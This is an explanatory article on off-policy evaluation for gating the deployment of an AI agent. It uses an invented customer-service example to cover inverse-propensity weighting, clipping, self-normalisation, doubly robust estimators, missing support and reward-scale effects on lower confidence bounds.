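# Deciding whether to deploy an AI agent from logged data: support, importance weighting and pessimistic lower bounds

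## Judging a new agent from an old agent's logs

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of one decision-maker's decisions to estimate how well another would do. By the early 2010s, web companies were using these methods to compare ways of choosing news articles and advertisements. The methods are now relevant to AI agents, programs that use language models to answer customers or write and run code for an organisation. Organisations keep changing their agents, and each time someone must decide whether the new version should replace the old one. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for approving such changes, puts logs first because the organisation already has them, whereas a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed, and new tests cost money and may not resemble real use.

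An estimate from an old agent's logs is enough to decide whether to deploy a new agent only if several assumptions hold. Some are easy to check, but at least one is nearly impossible to check from the logs alone.

### One agent, two actions

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent. When a customer writes in, the agent takes one of two actions: it resolves the case alone, or it hands the case to a person. The context is everything the software records about the case before that decision, such as the customer's message, the type of request and any earlier exchanges. Afterwards the shop records a reward, a number that measures how well the case went. The reward is 1 if the case closes within the hour and the customer does not write again about it within seven days, and 0 otherwise.

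A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The rule need not be written down. *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models from logged data, treats the model as inducing a policy because it maps prompts and contexts to responses. The logging policy is the one that produced the data, and the candidate policy is the one being considered for deployment. The baseline is the system now in use, which the shop keeps if it rejects the candidate. In this example the old agent is both the logging policy and the baseline, but a logging policy can also be human. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a company that wants to replace human operators can record the conversations those operators already hold.

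The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if the shop deployed it on a stated population, here everyone who writes in. In symbols,

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · r(x, a) ],

where π(a | x) is the probability that policy π takes action a in context x, r(x, a) is the average reward of that action in that context, and E averages over contexts as they arrive. The propensity of a logged decision is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took.

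In this invented example, the log holds 600 routine requests and 400 disputed charges, for a total of 1,000 cases. The old agent resolves a routine request alone with probability 0.9 and a dispute with probability 0.2. The propensity is therefore 0.2 for a dispute it resolved alone and 0.8 for one it handed over. The table gives the share of cases that ended with a reward of 1.

| Recorded context | Resolved alone | Handed to a person |
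|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 486 of 540 (90%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Disputed charge | 32 of 80 (40%) | 192 of 320 (60%) |
| All cases | 518 of 620 (84%) | 237 of 380 (62%) |

### Why the average logged reward is not enough

Over the whole log, 755 of 1,000 cases ended well. The average of 0.755 is a fair estimate of the old agent's value, because the old agent chose the actions. A candidate that treats routine requests exactly as before but resolves 60% of disputes alone instead of 20% would do worse. It would move 160 disputes from a person, where 60% end well, to the agent, where 40% do. There would be 32 fewer good outcomes, and the value would fall to 0.723. The bottom row of the table shows that cases resolved alone ended well far more often than cases handed over, but this is because most of the cases the old agent resolved alone were routine.

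The same thing happens in real data. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, cite a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had sent the milder cases to the less invasive procedure. Comparing results within each stone size or request type corrects the error in both examples, but this is possible only because someone recorded those details.

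Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort questions of this kind into seeing, doing and imagining. The bottom row shows how cases tended to end when the old agent resolved them alone, which is a question about seeing. The deployment decision depends on how cases would end if an agent resolved more of them alone, which is a question about doing. The shop can decide without knowing whether one particular customer would have fared better with a person, which is a question about imagining.

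Statisticians express the difference precisely with potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomized experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to other data. Before anyone acts, each case has two potential outcomes: Y(alone), the reward if the agent resolves it alone, and Y(person), the reward if it hands the case over. The log records only the outcome of the action taken, and collecting more cases doesn't fill in the other. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) call such data partially labelled in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. When Yahoo's front page showed a reader one article, the log recorded whether the reader clicked on it and nothing about the articles left out. The difference between the two outcomes can't be observed for any single case, but its average can be estimated across many. If the old agent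 chose which disputes to resolve alone at random, with the same probability for each, then the 80 it resolved alone are a fair sample of all 400, and their 40% can be used to estimate the average Y(alone) of the rest. The notation also requires that one customer's outcome not depend on how the agent treats another.

### Benchmarks, A/B tests and pilots

A benchmark runs the candidate itself on a fixed set of tasks, so the evaluator sees the results of the candidate's own actions, but on tasks that the benchmark's makers picked. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes such tasks as a convenience sample, not a representative one, and finds across eight agent benchmarks that rankings hold up better than absolute scores. A ranking can help the shop choose which of two models to examine first, but the shop needs to know how often the candidate would succeed with its own customers.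 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

In an A/B test, the shop would split its customers at random between the baseline and the candidate and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything, recorded or not, so the A/B test is the most trustworthy of these comparisons. It is also slow and expensive. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the Bing search engine's advertising system, report that each experiment required a complete implementation of the change and typically took a couple of months. A bad candidate can also harm customers, since it serves real people for as long as the test runs.

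Off-policy evaluation therefore usually serves as a filter before the A/B test. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes this order for recommendation systems. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, screened changes this way at the advertising company Criteo and compared the offline estimates with A/B test results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification system in which estimates from the old system's logs are used to choose which new policies to test online, on a fraction of traffic. The new policy passed the offline screen but performed about the same as the old one at first, then improved as it retrained on data it had generated.

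Old A/B tests can also serve as logs. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses them to judge whether a policy that adapts to each user is worth deploying. These tests are well suited to this because the experimenters set the propensities.

In a pilot, the candidate agent serves a limited group of users. The British government gave 641 people a version of its GOV.UK app with a built-in AI assistant, distributed through Apple's system for trial apps. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The assistant being tested produced these logs, so there is no need to correct for a different agent's actions. But the users and their tasks may not be representative, because people who install a trial app on an iPhone may ask different things from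 the public at large. In off-policy evaluation, the logs can cover ordinary customers, but another agent chose the actions.

### The deployment gate as an argument

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) showed how to get from an estimate to a decision. They were thinking of digital marketing at Adobe, where a bad policy costs money from the first day, and they argued that an estimate with no stated confidence was not enough to justify running a new policy. Their method takes old logs and a confidence level and returns a lower confidence bound, L. The probability that L exceeds the candidate's true value is at most δ, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

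A deployment gate is the rule for deciding, from a pessimistic lower bound and the checks behind it, whether to deploy the agent, refuse it or collect more data. The full argument for deploying has six premises.

1. The logs support the candidate's actions: in every context, the logging policy could have taken any action that the candidate might take. Otherwise some of the candidate's decisions have no recorded outcomes, and any figure for them is a guess.
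2. The evaluator knows the propensities. Wrong propensities make the correction for the old agent's habits too large or too small, and the estimate can err in either direction.
3. Nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and its outcome. If something did, differences between customers pass for effects of the agent's actions.
4. Episodes are independent of one another, and users and environment stay the same. Otherwise the log holds less information than its length suggests, or it describes conditions that the candidate will not meet.
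5. The bound is valid for the candidate actually chosen. If the team computed bounds for fifty candidates and kept the highest, the winner may owe its place to luck, and the stated confidence no longer applies to it.

Therefore the candidate's value is at least L, with confidence 1 − δ.

6. The reward captures what matters. If it does not, the gate can approve an agent that scores well and serves people badly.

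Therefore deploy the candidate if L exceeds the baseline's value by a chosen margin.

The rule deliberately favors the old agent. A candidate that resolved every routine request alone and handed over every dispute would succeed in 780 of 1,000 cases, against 755 for the old agent. The rule could still reject it, because a lower bound on its success rate from only 1,000 records can easily fall below 0.755. A rejection means there was too little evidence to approve the candidate, and doesn't show that it is worse.

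With language-model agents, even the propensities may be unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the logging policy as unknown and possibly a mixture of several model configurations. One can try to estimate the logging policy from further data, but *OTROPE* warns that this can introduce errors.

The requirement that nothing else changes is also strict. Zhao and colleagues point out that an undeclared change to a tool, or to the model served under an unchanged name, is enough to make logged steps unrepresentative. A prompt that tells the agent about the change is also enough, since the agent may then behave differently before the change has any direct effect.

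A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba resembles the running example and casts doubt on several premises. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers on the shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The company gave 302 of them an AI agent to supervise on standardized requests, while they still handled all other chats themselves. Compared with those of workers who had no agent, standardized chats became 16.8% shorter. Repeat contacts within seven days did not change significantly, but customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. A gate would have favoured the agent if it rewarded speed but refused it if it rewarded ratings, so the decision depends on the sixth premise. The reward in the running example, built from speed and repeat contacts, would have missed the fall in ratings.

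The agent also affected chats it did not handle. Its supervisors earned ratings 0.091 points higher on the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they could give those chats more attention. A log that records each case in isolation cannot capture this effect.

The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision and finished 35% of them without help. A monitoring algorithm handed over most of the others, but in 12.3% of chats the supervisor stepped in on personal judgment. Alibaba's data do not classify these takeovers as technical or emotional, so Wang and colleagues had to read the chats to form an impression. Whatever prompted a supervisor to step in may well have also affected how the chat ended. If it did and the logs omit it, the third premise fails.

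In the medical version of that premise, given in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), the data must contain all the information that clinicians used to choose a treatment. Few hospitals could guarantee this. Even so, research on learning from logged decisions almost always assumes it, according to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020). If some of that information is missing, adding more records of the same kind reduces the random error but not the resulting bias.

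## Importance weighting and its variance

The shop's log contains outcomes for both actions, but in the old agent's proportions. Survey statisticians faced a similar problem when they sampled some households more often than others, which distorted the unweighted average. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a correction that weights each sampled unit by one over its probability of selection, so a household with a one-in-ten chance represents ten households. Off-policy evaluation applies the same correction to actions.

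### The inverse-propensity estimator

Here π₀ is the logging policy, A is the action it took, R is the recorded reward, and Y(a) is the potential outcome of action a. For a single decision, a five-line derivation expresses the candidate's unobserved value as an average over the log.

(1) V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · E( Y(a) | x ) ]

(2) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · E( Y(a) | x, A = a ) ]

(3) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · E( R | x, A = a ) ]

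(4) = E[ Σₐ π₀(a | x) · ( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) · E( R | x, A = a ) ]

(5) = E[ w · R ] over the log, where w = π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)

Line 1 defines value. Line 2 assumes no confounding, which means that among cases with the same recorded context, those in which the old agent took action a would have the same average outcome under a as the rest. If the old agent kept the disputes that looked easy for some unrecorded reason, line 2 is false and no later step corrects the error. Line 3 makes a milder assumption, called consistency, that the recorded reward equals the potential outcome of the action taken.

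Line 4 multiplies and divides by the logging policy's probability. This step needs support because it would divide by zero for any action that the candidate might take but the old agent never takes. Strictly, line 2 needs support too, since otherwise it averages over cases that don't exist. Line 5 holds because a sum weighted by the logging policy's probabilities is an average over the log. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) lists consistency, the absence of confounding and support as separate assumptions, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

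The ratio w is the importance weight. Averaging the weighted rewards of n records gives the inverse-propensity estimator:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ

The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many logs of the same size would equal the candidate's value. It also matches the earlier result for the candidate that resolves 60% of disputes alone instead of 20%. The weights are 1 for routine requests, 0.6/0.2 = 3 for disputes resolved alone and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for disputes handed over. The 531 good routine outcomes therefore count once, the 32 good outcomes of disputes resolved alone count three times and the 192 good outcomes of disputes handed over count half. The total is 723 out of 1,000, or 0.723.

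### How many records the weights leave

A bolder candidate resolves 80% of disputes alone. In a log of 1,000 disputes with the same success rates as before, the old agent resolved 200 alone, and 80 of those ended well. It handed over the other 800, and 480 of those ended well. The weights are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for disputes resolved alone and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for those handed over, so the candidate's estimated success rate is (4 × 80 + 0.25 × 480)/1,000 = 0.44. The old agent's actual success rate was 0.56.

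The estimate of 0.44 is correct on average, but the 200 disputes resolved alone carry 80% of the total weight. One more good outcome among them raises the estimate by 0.004, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.033. If the candidate itself had handled the 1,000 disputes, these figures would be 0.001 and 0.016.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of records. It is roughly how many unweighted records, collected by running the candidate itself, would give the same precision:

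n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

When the weights average 1, this equals n divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 3.25, so the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 308. Survey researchers use a closely related measure, Kish's design effect. It assumes that the weights and outcomes are uncorrelated, according to *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for weighting surveys.

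Much of the loss in effective sample size depends on how often the old agent chose each action. If it had resolved half the disputes alone, the weights would have been 1.6 and 0.4, and the same 1,000 records would have had an effective sample size of about 735. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* therefore treats the logging probabilities as a choice to make in advance. More randomness in the log makes later evaluation easier, but it also gives more customers an action the old agent would normally avoid.

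Effective sample size measures only how concentrated the weights are among the records the shop holds. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the rewards drop out of the formula during its derivation. If the shop has 1,000 records and the candidate behaves exactly like the old agent, every weight is 1 and the formula gives 1,000. But if the reward depends on a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, those records will probably contain no example of it.

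The formula also leaves out large weights that happen not to appear in the log. Suppose the old agent resolved disputes alone with probability 0.001 and the candidate would do so half the time. A log of 1,000 records then has a 37% chance of containing no dispute resolved alone. In that case all the weights are equal and the formula gives 1,000, but the true mean squared weight is about 250, so the log is worth only about four records. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that the measure is unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail, that is, when rare and very large weights dominate their variance.

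Another simple check is to average the weights. With correct propensities and full support, the average should be about 1, and in this unlucky log it is 0.5. A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but a high one is not enough to show that the estimate is sound.

### Clipping and self-normalisation

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to cap the weights at a constant U:

V̂_clip = (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢ, U) · Rᵢ

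*Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) credits this technique, also called truncation, to a 2008 paper by Edward Ionides. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, derived the exact bias:

bias = E[ 1{w > U} · (U/w − 1) · r(x, a) ], with actions drawn from the candidate

The term 1{w > U} is 1 for clipped records and 0 for the rest. If rewards are non-negative, clipping can only bias the estimate downward, which can be used in constructing lower confidence bounds. If the shop scored an angry complaint as −1, clipping could bias the estimate upward.

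In the disputes example, a cap of 2 halves the standard error to 0.016 but moves the average estimate from 0.44 to 0.28. The cap does more harm than good here because the weights were never larger than 4. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports the same pattern on datasets with known true values. When propensities were kept at 0.02 or above, no weight could exceed 50, so a cap of 50 changed nothing, and a cap of 5 slightly increased the error. When the floor was lowered to 0.005, clipping reduced the median error of the inverse-propensity estimator from 0.111 to 0.090.

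*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the cap that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. Lichtenberg and colleagues instead tried to offset the bias from capping by also raising the smallest weights to a minimum. This reduced the overall error in a simulation with eight actions and 300 records, but they had no method for choosing the two limits. Raising the smallest weights also means that the estimate may now err in either direction, which is a drawback for a deployment gate.

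Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose a log of ten disputes happens to contain four that the old agent resolved alone, all successfully, and six that it handed over, all unsuccessfully. The inverse-propensity estimate is 4 × 4/10 = 1.6, an impossible success rate. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead, giving 16/17.5, or about 0.91. This is still far too high, but the self-normalised estimate always stays between 0 and 1 when the rewards do (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*).

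Dividing by the sum of the weights biases the estimate. With a single record, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the logged reward, which reflects the old agent's value rather than the candidate's. As the number of records n grows, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the chance error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible in large logs.

For the 1,000 disputes, self-normalisation lowers the standard error from 0.033 to 0.028. By direct comparison of variances, the log is equivalent to about 313 records with self-normalisation and 221 without it. The formula's figure of 308 is close to the first of these because the formula approximates the precision of the self-normalised estimator, as Elvira and colleagues explain. However, in the simulations of *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalisation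 helped in some settings with very large weights but elsewhere made little difference or slightly increased the error.

### The direct and doubly robust estimators

The direct method uses no weights. The shop fits a reward model r̂(x, a), which predicts the average reward of each action in each context, and averages the predictions over the actions that the candidate would take:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a)

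The variance is low, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, note that the model is typically fitted without considering the candidate, so it may be accurate mainly for actions that the candidate rarely takes. In the shop's log, for example, four in five disputes went to a person, whereas the candidate would handle that same share itself.

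The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and uses the logged rewards to correct them:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · ( Rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, Aᵢ) ) ]

If the propensities are correct, the correction removes the model's bias, however poor the model is. A bad enough model can raise the variance, but a good one lowers it, because the weights then multiply the prediction errors, which are smaller than the rewards.

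Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification datasets. They chose a label at random for each example, revealed only whether that label was right, and used the hidden answers to compute the true value of a new classifier. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had a much larger bias than the other two estimators, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than the inverse-propensity one. Conditions were ideal for the weighted estimators because the experimenters had set the propensities themselves.

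The table compares the methods on the 1,000 disputes, where the candidate's true value is 0.44.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Running the candidate on 1,000 disputes | 0.44 | 0.016 |
| Inverse-propensity | 0.44 | 0.033 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| Self-normalised | 0.44 | 0.028 |
| Doubly robust with a perfect reward model | 0.44 | 0.028 |

Even a perfect reward model brings only a modest gain here. It can predict that 40% of disputes resolved alone end well but not which ones, so the weights still magnify the randomness in individual outcomes. The gain would be larger if the recorded context predicted those outcomes well.

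The reward model must also be independent of the records used for the correction. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend splitting the log at random, fitting the model on one part and computing the estimate on the other. If the team used logged data to build the candidate, the evaluation must exclude those records too.

### When the propensities are wrong

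Suppose the old agent resolved disputes alone with probability 0.2, but the logged probability is 0.1. The weights become 8 and 0.22 instead of 4 and 0.25, and the inverse-propensity estimate rises from 0.44 to 0.75. The candidate is worse than the old agent, which scored 0.56, but now looks much better.

In general, if ρ is the true propensity divided by the one used, each action's contribution to the estimate is multiplied by ρ, so using half the true propensity doubles the contribution. The average weight can reveal such an error, and here it is 1.78 instead of 1. An average near 1 is weaker evidence that the propensities are correct, because errors in different contexts can cancel. Self-normalisation would give 0.42 here because it divides by the same inflated weights, but it relies on the errors being similar across the records that matter most.

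Dudík and colleagues give the bias of each estimator in terms of ρ and the reward model's error, Δ = r̂ − r, averaging over the candidate's actions:

| Estimator | Bias |
|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | E[ (ρ − 1) · r ] |
| Direct | E[ Δ ] |
| Doubly robust | E[ (1 − ρ) · Δ ] |

The last line shows why the estimator is called doubly robust. The bias is zero if either the propensities are right (ρ = 1) or the reward model is right (Δ = 0), and it is small if both are nearly right. It can be large if both are badly wrong. Suppose the reward model predicts 50% success for disputes resolved alone instead of 40%. The direct method then gives 0.52, while the doubly robust estimator with the correct propensity gives the true value, 0.44. With a reported propensity of 0.1 the doubly robust estimator gives 0.36, and with 0.05 it gives 0.20, which is much further from the true value than the direct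 method's estimate.

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) notes that in a set of published simulations, when both models were wrong, the doubly robust method beat both simpler methods in only one of the examples, and only slightly.

Double robustness also doesn't protect against an unmeasured confounder. The reward model and the propensities both rely on the recorded context, so a missing detail can make both wrong. In contexts where the old agent never took a given action, there are no logged rewards to correct the reward model's predictions for that action.

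### Known and estimated propensities

The safest source of propensities is the old agent's software, if it records the probability of each action when the agent acts. Otherwise, the shop must estimate them from the log. However, estimated propensities can give a more accurate result than the true ones.

Suppose the old agent happens to resolve 230 of the 1,000 disputes alone instead of the expected 200, with success rates unchanged. Using the true propensity of 0.2 gives those 230 cases too much total weight, and the estimate is 0.48. Using the observed frequency of 0.23 as the estimated propensity corrects for the chance excess in this log, lowering the weight from 4 to about 3.48 and returning the estimate to 0.44.

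*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for single decisions. In large samples, weighting by propensities estimated from overall action frequencies is at least as accurate as weighting by the true ones. Using action frequencies within each context is at least as accurate as using overall frequencies, even if the logging policy ignored context. This is because the estimated weights implicitly add the doubly robust correction, with average logged rewards serving as the reward model. However, they also increase bias in small samples.

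Record-keeping is still necessary despite this result, which applies when there are few enough contexts to count or when the model used to estimate the propensities can represent the real logging policy. Conversations with a language-model agent rarely repeat exactly, so the shop would need a model to estimate their propensities, and this introduces the errors *OTROPE* warns about. Estimation also can't recover the influence of anything the log omits.

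Even a recorded probability may be wrong. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their software can report each token's probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model weights, because their arithmetic differs. A shop that later recomputes propensities with different software could have the same problem.

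Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list further causes. One is top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens had a combined probability of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.45 is drawn with probability 0.5. If the log records 0.45, the token's weight is 11% too large, and such errors can multiply over a long response. The generating program may also be running an older version of the model, and converting the text back into tokens can produce a different sequence from the one the model generated.

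The software can avoid some of these errors by recording the exact tokens, the probabilities it drew them from, and the model version at the time of each decision.

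## Support: what the logs can and cannot say

Accurate propensities don't help when one of them is zero. Suppose the old agent always handed disputes under £10 to a person, who could waive the charge on the spot. Of the 1,000 logged cases, 100 were these small disputes. A candidate would resolve them and every routine request alone, and hand over all larger disputes. The old agent sometimes resolved the other 900 cases alone and sometimes handed them over, but the log has no small dispute that an agent resolved alone.

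Fixed rules often leave gaps like this, as when clinical guidelines rule out a treatment for certain patients, an example Tamano gives. New abilities leave gaps too, because the log has no outcomes for actions that didn't exist when the old agent was running. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods cannot evaluate such actions.

### Support, overlap and coverage

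Support requires that the old agent could have taken the candidate's action in the same context, however rarely. Overlap also requires the importance weights to stay below a stated limit, which excludes very small propensities. Coverage depends on the particular log, which must contain enough records of the candidate's actions. The table applies these conditions to a log of 1,000 disputes, a candidate that would resolve half of them on its own, and a weight limit of 100.

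| How the old agent treated disputes | Support | Overlap | Coverage of disputes resolved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always handed them over | Fails | Fails | No records |
| Resolved one in a million alone | Holds | Fails: weight of 500,000 | Almost certainly no records |
| Resolved one in five alone, with no two contexts alike | Holds | Holds: weight of 2.5 | About 200 records, each in a different context |

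The old agent in the first row is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same context. Many commercial systems work this way, and so does a coding agent that always runs its most probable command. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes automated auctions for online advertising, where the highest bidder's advertisement appears with probability one and all others with probability zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a website can list three items in six orders. The old system always uses the same order, and the candidate would use that order only 10% of the time, so the log has no outcomes for 90% of the candidate's decisions.

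In the second row, support holds and the inverse-propensity estimator is unbiased. Yet 999 logs in 1,000 would contain no dispute resolved alone, so the estimate would leave out half of what the candidate does. In the remaining log, a single success would add 500 to the estimate of a success rate that cannot exceed 1. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, call a zero propensity a structural violation and a tiny one a practical violation. Enough data would overcome a practical violation but not a structural one, though the shop may never collect that much.

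The third row is less of a problem than it looks if the software recorded the propensities, because importance weighting averages over contexts and doesn't need any of them to repeat. Without those records, the shop cannot tell by counting whether the other action was possible, because each context appears only once, with one action.

Recording more detail can also reveal gaps in support. If the shop's log gave only the type of request, the old agent would appear to resolve any dispute alone with probability 0.2. Once the log includes the amount, the propensity is zero for the 100 small disputes and about 0.27 for the rest. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, point out that extra details make it more plausible that nothing unrecorded influenced the action, but make support harder to satisfy. Leaving out the amount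 wouldn't close the gap, and it would make the amount an unmeasured confounder.

### The bias from missing actions

The standard analysis of missing support comes from Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. Let U(x) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in context x. The weighted average over the log includes nothing from U(x), so on average it falls short of the candidate's value by whatever those actions would have earned:

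bias = − E[ Σ_{a ∈ U(x)} π(a | x) · r(x, a) ]

The size of the gap is the unsupported mass, the share of the candidate's decisions that the old agent would never have made:

D = E[ Σ_{a ∈ U(x)} π(a | x) ]

Sachdeva and colleagues call D the support divergence. For the shop, it is 0.1, because the candidate would resolve 100 of the 1,000 cases in a way the old agent never did.

If the shop can still query the old agent's probabilities, it can compute D directly by averaging over the logged contexts. Otherwise it can use the average importance weight, whose expected value is 1 − D. In the shop's log the average weight is 0.9. If the propensities are correct, the shortfall from 1 in the earlier check on the weights therefore estimates the unsupported mass. The shortfall does not show whether the missing actions were impossible or just too rare to appear, and the estimate can be imprecise. If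 the smallest non-zero propensity is 0.01, Sachdeva and colleagues' guarantee requires about 7.4 million records to estimate D to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The bias doesn't depend on the number of records, so a larger log doesn't reduce it. Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate this with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad policy has an unsupported mass of 0.6. Suppose that each of its unsupported actions would earn −1. They would contribute −0.6 to its value, and its supported actions would contribute −0.1. The log contains only the supported part, so the bad policy's estimate is −0.1, the same as the good policy's if the good policy is fully supported. Even with unlimited data, a team that chose the higher estimate could pick either policy. If the unsupported mass were slightly above 0.6, the bad policy could have the higher estimate.

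### Why the reward scale matters

The inverse-propensity estimator in effect assigns a reward of zero to every action missing from the logs. Whether this is cautious or reckless depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

Suppose the success rates are still 90% for routine requests resolved alone and 60% for disputes handed over. The candidate would then succeed in 540 of the 600 routine requests and 180 of the 300 larger disputes, but the log has no data on how it would do on the 100 small ones. If a good outcome scores 1 and a bad one 0, the estimate is 0.72, which would be the candidate's value if every small dispute ended badly. Now suppose the shop scores good outcomes as 0 and bad ones as −1. The candidate would be expected to fail in 180 of the 900 requests the log covers, so the estimate is −0.18, or 0.82 on the first scale. That would be its value if every small dispute ended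 well. The old agent's value is 0.755 on the first scale and −0.245 on the second, so the candidate looks worse than the old agent on the first scale and better on the second, even though the log and the customers are the same.

Thomas and colleagues rescale all rewards to between 0 and 1 before weighting them. They prove in an appendix that missing support can then only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on that expected estimate is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. With non-negative rewards, the gate's guarantee therefore still holds when its first premise, support, fails, although the gate may reject good candidates. If rewards are negative, the bound can be too high, and the gate can approve a candidate it should have rejected.

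The repair follows from the bias formula. Each missing decision would earn at least the minimum possible reward, r_min, so

V(π) ≥ E[ w · R ] + r_min · D

On the shop's second scale this gives −0.18 − 0.1 = −0.28, which is 0.72 on the first scale. For the bad policy in the earlier example, it gives −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7, which is that policy's true value. When r_min is zero, the extra term is zero and the plain estimate is already the worst case.

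A shop that applies this formula to a finite log must allow for chance error in the first term. If r_min is negative and the shop has to estimate D, it must allow for error there too. It can avoid handling the two separately by subtracting r_min from every reward before weighting and adding it back afterwards:

E[ w · (R − r_min) ] + r_min = E[ w · R ] + r_min · (1 − E[w]) = E[ w · R ] + r_min · D

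The shifted rewards are never negative, so the shop needs only one lower bound, on their weighted average.

Self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights, removes this protection. As the log grows, its estimate approaches E[ w · R ] / (1 − D), as if the unsupported decisions would earn as much on average as the supported ones. Suppose half of a candidate's decisions are unsupported and would earn 0, while the rest earn 0.8 on average. The table gives the large-log results for these rewards and for the same rewards with 1 subtracted from each.

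| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Inverse-propensity estimate | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Inverse-propensity estimate plus r_min · D | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The self-normalised estimate is 0.4 too high on both scales. For the shop's candidate it is 0.72/0.9 = 0.80, above the old agent's 0.755. That figure is correct only if 80% of small disputes would end well with the agent resolving them alone, and the log contains no evidence for this.

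### Avoiding the gap

If we ignore chance error, the log shows that the candidate's value is between 0.72 and 0.82. The candidate beats the old agent only if more than 35% of small disputes would end well when the candidate resolves them alone.

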